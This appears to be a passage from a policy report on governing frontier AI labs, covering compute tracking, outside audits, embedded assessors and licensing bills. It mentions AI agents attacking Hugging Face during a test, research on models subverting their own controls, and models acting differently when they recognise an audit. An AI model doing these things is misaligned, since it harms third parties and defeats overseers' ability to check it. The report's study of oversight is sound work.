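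Trust in the hardware is another problem. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The American bill proposing location checks includes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch", according to *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it. But a foreign government may not believe this about a chip whose design it can't examine. Publishing the design of the security parts would help, as would sharing control of any licences among several countries, though nobody has worked out in detail how this sharing would work.

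Countries could start with a less demanding system, modeled on the rules against money laundering. Banks around the world follow similar rules because governments agreed on common standards and review one another's performance, and Heim and colleagues suggest the same approach for compute providers. This would not constrain a government that wanted to cheat, but it would leave private companies with fewer places to rent chips unobserved.

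### What compute records miss

All these tools are designed to detect a large amount of computing in one place or under one name, but some frontier research doesn't use computing that way.

Distributed training spreads one run over many sites. Start-ups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. In one case, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. These models are still small. Training one with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. It is unclear whether the method can scale to frontier models. If it does, Ansari expects that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling computers in general.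 That seems too strong while frontier training still depends on a small number of enormous sites, but it is a reason not to base an oversight system on compute alone.

Distillation, in which a large model is used to train a smaller one, also weakens compute records. If a company distils somebody else's model, its own records show only the much smaller second run and don't indicate what the resulting model can do. If a lab trains the large model itself, that run is as visible as any other, even if the lab never releases the model. In that case, compute monitoring works better than rules that apply only from release.

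Small experiments are a larger gap, because much of the progress in AI comes from them. Researchers test new ideas on small models before starting a large run. An experiment of 10^24 operations takes 1,000 chips 29 days, and a big lab may have many under way at once. An experiment of 10^23 operations, the level at which Executive Order 14110 covered biological models, takes 100 chips the same time. Those 100 chips would draw about as much power as training BLOOM did. Satellites would not find them, and a registry that covered every group of 100 chips would include universities, banks and film studios.

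Research that relies on inference (running models) is becoming harder to distinguish from training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks similar to answering customers' questions. A lab that uses thousands of AI agents to do research may use enormous amounts of compute without starting any training run that would count under a law. In the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a meter on the chips would have shown only that a well-known lab was using its own capacity. Ansari found almost no published work on how to govern this kind of computing.

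Counting a developer's whole computing capacity would avoid some of these problems. Each developer could report all the chips it owns or rents, and how it divides their time among training, experiments, internal agents and customers. The total would cover small experiments and inference as well as large runs, and officials could check it against chip sales, provider records and electricity bills. But they couldn't check the division among uses from outside, because an hour of internal agent work and an hour of customer service can look the same on a power meter. Someone would have to examine the developer's own logs.

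## Audits and outside assessors inside the labs

A developer's logs show how it divides its computing power among training, experiments and customers, and its emails and meeting notes show whether anyone followed the safety plan. Outsiders can check these records only if the developer agrees or the law requires access. Financial auditors have had this kind of access for generations. They read a company's books, interview its staff and sign an opinion that investors rely on. AI labs began to admit outsiders on roughly comparable terms in 2026, so far almost entirely by choice.

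### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the company first agree on the audit's scope, including which models, risks and dates it covers, and on the standard the auditor will apply. A narrow scope can decide the outcome in advance. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. A wide scope can include models that customers have never used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies instead of single models. The evaluators plan to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not the companies release anything.

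The auditor then needs access. For that report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

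When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report by Anthropic, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR also used five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. An interview depends on the employee's memory and candour, and a document may describe a policy nobody follows. Raw logs are harder to fake, and a test the auditor runs is better evidence still, if the model behaves normally during it.

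The auditor compares the evidence with the standard and writes up the findings, including anything the evidence couldn't settle. Before publication, the company usually checks the draft for secrets. The auditor can partly make up for any cuts by reporting on them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, it read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers could then learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were reasonable without seeing the redacted material.

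Finally, the company explains what it will change, and the auditor returns to check whether it did. Without this follow-up, the same weakness can appear in the report every year.

How much an audit can establish depends heavily on the auditor's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this explicit. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a system for a limited time with limited non-public information and must trust much of what the company says. Each higher level requires deeper access and relies less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

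### A weak plan, faithfully followed

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework would be good enough if followed. The federal FRONTIER bill would require annual compliance audits for large developers, plus adequacy assessments at least every six months for very large ones.

Suppose a lab's framework says that it will give each new model a 50-question biology test before staff use it, and that a vice-president will review any model that scores above 90%. The lab runs the test, the model scores 84%, and staff start using it. An auditor who finds the test, the score and the date will report full compliance. An adequacy assessor would ask where the 90% came from, how relevant the questions are to making a weapon, whether the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, and why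 a vice-president with a release date to meet has the final say. The lab could do badly on all of these points and still pass its compliance audit.

Compliance audits can also give companies a reason to promise less. A lab that promises 20 demanding tests and completes 19 has deviated from its framework, while a lab that promises one easy test and runs it gets a clean report. The bill counters this by telling the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would help if officials made them demanding.

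The adequacy assessment has its own, surprisingly loose standard. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer does enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the assessor puts the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. The definition gives no extra weight to harm that falls on people who get none of the benefits, and a company can make its model more likely to pass by forecasting benefits optimistically.

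Adequacy assessors follow a stricter reporting procedure than compliance auditors. A compliance auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. An adequacy assessor must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company can't negotiate over the wording first. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must file a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The bill doesn't clearly require a developer to follow the recommendations, although it directs the Under Secretary to define when correction is mandatory.

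### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto them.

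Anthropic can require redactions, though. Amodei had said the redactions would cover security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and that Anthropic couldn't cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

An early test of the terms came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, one of the things outsiders most want to know. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that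 evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason for keeping evidence private is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help others doing it. Still, readers have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions, which is better than having only Anthropic's word. METR's word would be enough if the evidence were clear-cut, but METR wrote that much of what it couldn't show had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't examine it.

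Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. It gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture does not fit that principle well, because in December 2025 it formed a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers.

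### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's September promise with a similar one. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR had already tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and reported gaps in October.

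Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and cheating.

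NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

An audit with an agreed scope works for answering a question someone has already thought of. Transluce, for example, may well find out whether OpenAI's deception tests are any good. But a team reviewing those tests would have no reason to come across an alert that on-call staff had dismissed, such as the one in June before the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who can explore the company's systems and talk to anybody has a better chance of noticing something like that.

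The table compares both arrangements with the adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER bill.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope | All information reasonably necessary, on request |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it; METR can say so | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Public version only; officials can review it |
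| Publication | METR publishes; an early report followed the announcement by three weeks | Assessors publish; OpenAI can ask for delay | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |
| Payment | METR relies on donations | Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest | Developer hires the assessor; regulations would govern conflicts |
| Replacement | Anthropic can end the arrangement | Pilots run for fixed periods | Developer chooses among licensed organisations |

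Under the bill, a developer could place only narrowly tailored restrictions on how assessors handle its secrets, and the assessor would have to report any material limit on access. The government could also read the full report, a right that neither voluntary arrangement gives a public authority.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, asks frontier developers for four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

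1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and makes sure that they don't hack or otherwise enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

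Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX owns, signed the accord. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the companies agreed on the text, but that neither company signed. It also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, so one of the companies to be audited largely wrote the terms.

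The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

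All of this remains voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish, and Duball reported at the signing that there is no enforcement mechanism. Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and the company writes those standards itself. This arrangement looks much closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment. Under the four layers, the auditor's reports go to the board, with no mention of publishing them.

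The accord could still have some effect. Before September, some signatories had never promised to let an outside auditor examine their controls, and a board that receives a bad report will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. The text also leaves room for future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Amodei calling the accord only "a start".

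### Laws that require audits

Illinois appears to be the only American state that requires frontier labs to be audited. Starting on 1 January 2028, SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law also specifies what auditors can see, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

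California and Virginia have so far worked on the supply of auditors. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits, but neither measure requires labs to buy audits. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, though a developer could comply by describing very little. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state might license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027.

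In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. China's ethics rules require outside experts to give some projects a second review, but this happens before the work begins and isn't an audit of the work itself.

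### Auditors who depend on the company

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out in 2001. Transparency Coalition correctly cites the case as proof that auditors have their reputations at stake, but Andersen knew of that risk and still approved the accounts.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then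 polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk from a frontier model. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that who picks and pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports.

The FRONTIER bill only partly addresses auditors' conflicts of interest. For the yearly audit, it bans any payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. An auditor could still go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to try to reproduce an earlier one's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose its own assessor, and the bill doesn't limit how often it could switch. A regulator could instead assign assessors and pay them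 from a levy on the labs, which would cost the companies about the same.

The bill would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would take on the work without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But protection this broad would leave a careless assessor with little to fear beyond losing its licence.

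METR avoids the fee problem because its policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, apart from free use of their models. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its social ties to the labs are harder to deal with. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. Embedding assessors in the labs could make this problem worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

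Leicht, a writer on AI policy, accepts that familiarity makes evaluators less adversarial but thinks the problem is worst while labs can decide whether to be evaluated. If the government required labs to give access, evaluators could annoy them without losing it. Leicht also suggests rotating evaluators. The argument about incentives seems right, though a legal mandate wouldn't make evaluators less fond of their friends at the labs.

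### Too few people and unsettled methods

Six assessors at each of the accord's six signatories would total only 36 people. Chiodo's standard would require many more, because he thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, and that any role it lacks goes unaudited. People with those skills can usually earn far more at a lab. Leicht says METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, Apollo Research is "getting there", and several others can do parts of it.

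Because of the shortage, the same few organisations have inside access to rival companies. METR now has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it a good target for anyone who wants the secrets of either. It has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

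A law could help create the auditing profession, since firms will train auditors if they can count on clients. The FRONTIER bill allows for the shortage of auditors by letting assessors subcontract specialist work. It also delays the adequacy duty until a year after the government first licenses an organisation with the capacity to take it on. The duty would never start if no suitable organisation applied for a licence.

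Auditors also lack an agreed method. Accountants can test a company's books against detailed standards, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and dates from 2023, several generations of models ago. METR, one of the organisations doing outside assessments, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

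A test of hacking ability can be out of date within months, but an auditor can ask the same questions about monitoring every year, such as whether it covers all the models in use, who receives the alerts and how quickly they act. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on these procedures as on the model. Companies could therefore begin auditing their procedures now, while evaluators keep working on better tests of the models.

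### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently when it is being audited. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason at greater length and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

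Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Embedded assessors are well placed to do this because they can read logs of the model's ordinary work for the company's own staff, where tests would be rare. Apollo Research argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose early in development, so testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught it.

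Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. A model that would misbehave only if given a rare opportunity will look fine in a sample of routine coding tasks. Assessors probably need both kinds of evidence, and should trust a good result less when the two disagree. They also need to be able to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, so the question about detectable reasoning may be the most important part of Apollo Research's pilot.

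### Resident examiners and government assessors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Federal examiners have worked full time inside the largest American banks for decades. The bank doesn't choose them and can't remove them. They can demand any record, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR has a desk and a computer at Anthropic but none of these powers. Gyges writes that it has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

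Authority isn't enough either, because examiners may not use it forcefully. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix its problems. The bank had an ordinary weakness that examiners understood well. Examiners at an AI lab would have to act on much less certain evidence, against a company racing its rivals.

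The government could do the assessing itself. Under the June 2026 executive order on voluntary pre-release testing, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough for review, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The order gave no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. Trump has said he is also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

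Leicht would rather have the government require access and let independent organisations do the work. In his view, Washington lacks the experts, its agencies are fighting over who controls AI policy, and lab employees would stop talking if officials joined their chat channels. He also thinks it too intrusive for the state to place its people inside private companies, as he says the Chinese Communist Party does. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does some of the most advanced testing anywhere, which weakens his point about expertise. His worry about intrusion is more serious, particularly for a company that has quarrelled with the administration.

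Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time and proposes that the White House simply tell the labs what it wants, since they have so far been too cautious to risk refusing. He admits this is an objectionable way to govern. It would also make access to the labs depend on an administration's continued interest.

### Labs that decline

When access is voluntary, a lab can refuse it. Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and all Chinese developers are non-signatories, so they can develop frontier models without hiring an auditor under the accord. A company that signs can still meet the December deadline by hiring an undemanding firm and giving it a narrow scope.

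The companies that have admitted METR and the other assessors are also likely to be those most confident about what an assessor would find, or most eager to look responsible, so good reports from them are weak evidence about other companies. Even under the Illinois mandate, a lab with no product could refuse every assessor in 2028 without breaking state law, because it would fall below the revenue threshold.

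## Licensing and registration

Registration or licensing would make some of a lab's work illegal until the lab had filed certain information or obtained permission. By contrast, a lab can legally refuse a voluntary assessment, and under most disclosure rules it can keep working whether or not anyone has read its report.

### Four things a law could require before work starts

Registration, the lightest option, requires a developer to file information before starting work. Officials can't refuse a complete filing, so registration stops only developers who don't file. It can still reveal research that disclosure rules miss, because most disclosure duties begin at release and a lab that never releases anything can stay unknown. If registration were required before a large training run, officials would know about the lab while the model was still in training.

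A licence for the developer goes further, because a regulator has to approve the company first. The regulator would examine the company's security, monitoring and the people in charge. The licence would cover everything the company did, including small experiments and internal agents that don't appear in any release report. But the regulator judges the company as a whole and may never hear of an individual reckless experiment.

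Approval could instead apply to each training run or each release. Approving releases would not cover models that stay inside the lab. Approving training runs would, but dangerous abilities can appear partway through a run, after the regulator has approved it. A regulator could therefore approve a run in stages, for example up to 10^26 operations, and require tests before the developer continued.

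China already has something close to a system for approving releases. Many generative AI services must pass a security assessment and be registered before companies can offer them to the public. The authorities have registered hundreds, which suggests that a government can process a large number of approvals. But the assessments focus heavily on political content, and a company doesn't need one for a model that only its own staff use.

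A government can also license auditors instead of labs. A lab then needs no permission for its research, but it must admit an auditor whom officials consider competent. The auditor might find experiments that the lab left out of its own reports, which a disclosure rule alone would not reveal.

### From a 2023 white paper to the bills of 2026

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments set safety standards, require registration and reporting, and make developers comply. They suggested that a supervisory authority could identify and punish violations, or that the government could license "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all contributors endorsed every claim.

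The idea had support in the Senate that year. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. A later Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, proposed a new office in the Commerce Department. Congress passed none of these proposals.

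Hawley's next attempt, the 2025 bill enforced by a ban on deployment, was less demanding. It would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the U.S. Senate text, developers comply by taking part in the programme and giving officials what they request, so a developer whose model did badly could apparently still release it.

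In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing its limits on state law, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The much shorter FRONTIER bill followed in July. OpenAI, the policy writer Dean Ball, and the sponsors of a proposed ban on superintelligence have each put forward a different design.

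| Proposal | What must come first | Can anyone refuse? | A model that stays in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill, 2025 | Taking part in federal testing, before release | Not if the developer cooperates | Outside the ban on deployment |
| Ball's certification, 2025 | Nothing, since developers choose whether to take part | The private certifier can refuse a certificate | Covered only if the developer takes part |
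| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Federal evaluation, before public release | No | Periodic outside assessment, but no approval |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | A filing by large developers; a licence for verifiers | Officials can refuse the verifier, but not the filing | Covered |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Federal approval before deployment, after a pause | Yes | Covered by the pause and the ban |

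### What registration under the FRONTIER bill would reveal

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. This requirement differs from a licence because the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete and truthful statement.

The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A private company lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners with at least 50%. The company renews the statement every year, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information changes materially. Officials would publish a list of registered developers and would know whom to call in an emergency, but the statement doesn't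 include the company's models, training plans or computing clusters.

Registration also comes too late to catch a newcomer's first frontier training run. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", so a company doesn't qualify until it starts such a run. It must also meet the revenue and spending thresholds for large developers, and then it has 90 days to file. A 100,000-chip cluster like the one described earlier takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so it could finish three runs of that size before the filing deadline.

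Registration binds only developers that the law already covers. A lab with no revenue doesn't have to register, however much it spends. A company that hides a training run won't appear on the list, and officials can't tell from the list that the company is missing. They would need another source, such as chip sales or a cloud provider's records.

Registration becomes more useful once officials have that source. If they discovered that an unlisted company had trained a frontier model, they would have to show that the company qualified as large and hadn't filed, but not that the model was dangerous. A compute provider could also check the list before renting out a huge cluster, though the bill doesn't require this. States couldn't easily fill the gaps, because the bill would stop them from imposing new registration or approval requirements on AI developers to reduce catastrophic risk.

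### Licensing the verifier

The FRONTIER bill would license the independent verification organisations that assess very large developers. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests, how it would get developers to correct problems, how it would keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. Current testing methods can't ensure this, so officials would have to interpret the words loosely or license nobody.

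The Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if it departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence, uses methods that have become obsolete, or has verified a model that turns out to fall short. In the last case, the organisation can keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and the model fell short only because the developer didn't make that fix. A verifier can therefore protect itself by reporting problems, which should offset some of the temptation to please a client.

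King expects competition to improve the work too, since no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier. The idea goes back to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in April 2023. King is probably right about speed and price, but a developer may also prefer a lenient verifier, and the threat of losing a licence has to outweigh that preference.

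The threat of losing a licence falls on the verifier, not the lab. If a verifier lost its licence, the lab would have to hire another but could keep training in the meantime. The bill has no provision for what happens if no licensed verifier remains. It does require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who has stronger powers.

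### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence but can choose the hearing officer.
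3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding and reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

If a developer waited until the tenth day to request a hearing, the Secretary might not decide until the fortieth, leaving five days to issue a final order. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order based on the same facts.

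Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A lab might therefore have to stop work for up to 45 days before any judge considered the evidence. After that, the federal district court in Washington could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing a case wouldn't automatically pause it.

The bill is less clear about when the Secretary may suspend a model than about the timetable. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this would let the Secretary suspend any model that has a material chance of causing a disaster some day, even if the disaster isn't close. A developer would answer that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is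 near. A cautious Secretary might hesitate to use the power until a court had settled the question.

This part of the bill applies to frontier developers of any size. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one. But the Secretary first has to learn of the danger, and for a lab with no revenue and no verifier, the main source of that information would be the lab's own incident reports.

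The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but if the Secretary decided not to act, no other federal official could act on that ground.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for much less than Altman did in 2023. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

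Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as the blueprint, writes that the "mandatory" requirement is closer to "advisory". The deadline rule makes this worse by weakening the requirement most when CAISI is busiest. If five labs each released eight covered versions a year, CAISI would have 40 to evaluate. A team that needs 30 days per evaluation can complete about 12 a year, so CAISI would need four teams. With three, it would finish about 36, and the other four versions could be released unevaluated. Releases also tend to cluster, which would raise that number. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late, which would keep the deadline without making release automatic.

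The evaluation wouldn't cover models that stay in the lab. For those, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, covering internal use, security and progress towards AI that improves itself. These assessments could reveal a good deal, but they would not require labs to get permission. The blueprint's incident reporting covers only deployed models, so it would have excluded most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

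OpenAI went further in September, when its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that companies should have to notify anyone whose systems their models break into during development or evaluation. Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but didn't propose a licence.

Anthropic proposed a stronger regime eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. According to Khan, it was modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. A deployment can be reversed if customers use the model through the company's servers, but not if people have already downloaded its weights.

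### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an incentive instead of a prohibition. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models, while developers that stayed out would face ordinary liability.

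Voluntary certification that offers developers protection from liability avoids some of the problems with coverage thresholds, since a small but ambitious lab could join without anyone calculating its training compute. It also keeps no one out of the market. However, a victim of misuse might have no claim against the developer, even if the certifier had been careless. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" of this kind.

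Ball's offer would do little to bring unseen research under review. A lab that sells nothing has no customers who could misuse its models, so it gains nothing from protection against lawsuits over such misuse. A lab with customers might join, and the certifier could then examine its internal research as a condition of the certificate. But the labs with the most reason to join would be those whose products outsiders can already test.

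### Prohibiting some research outright

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

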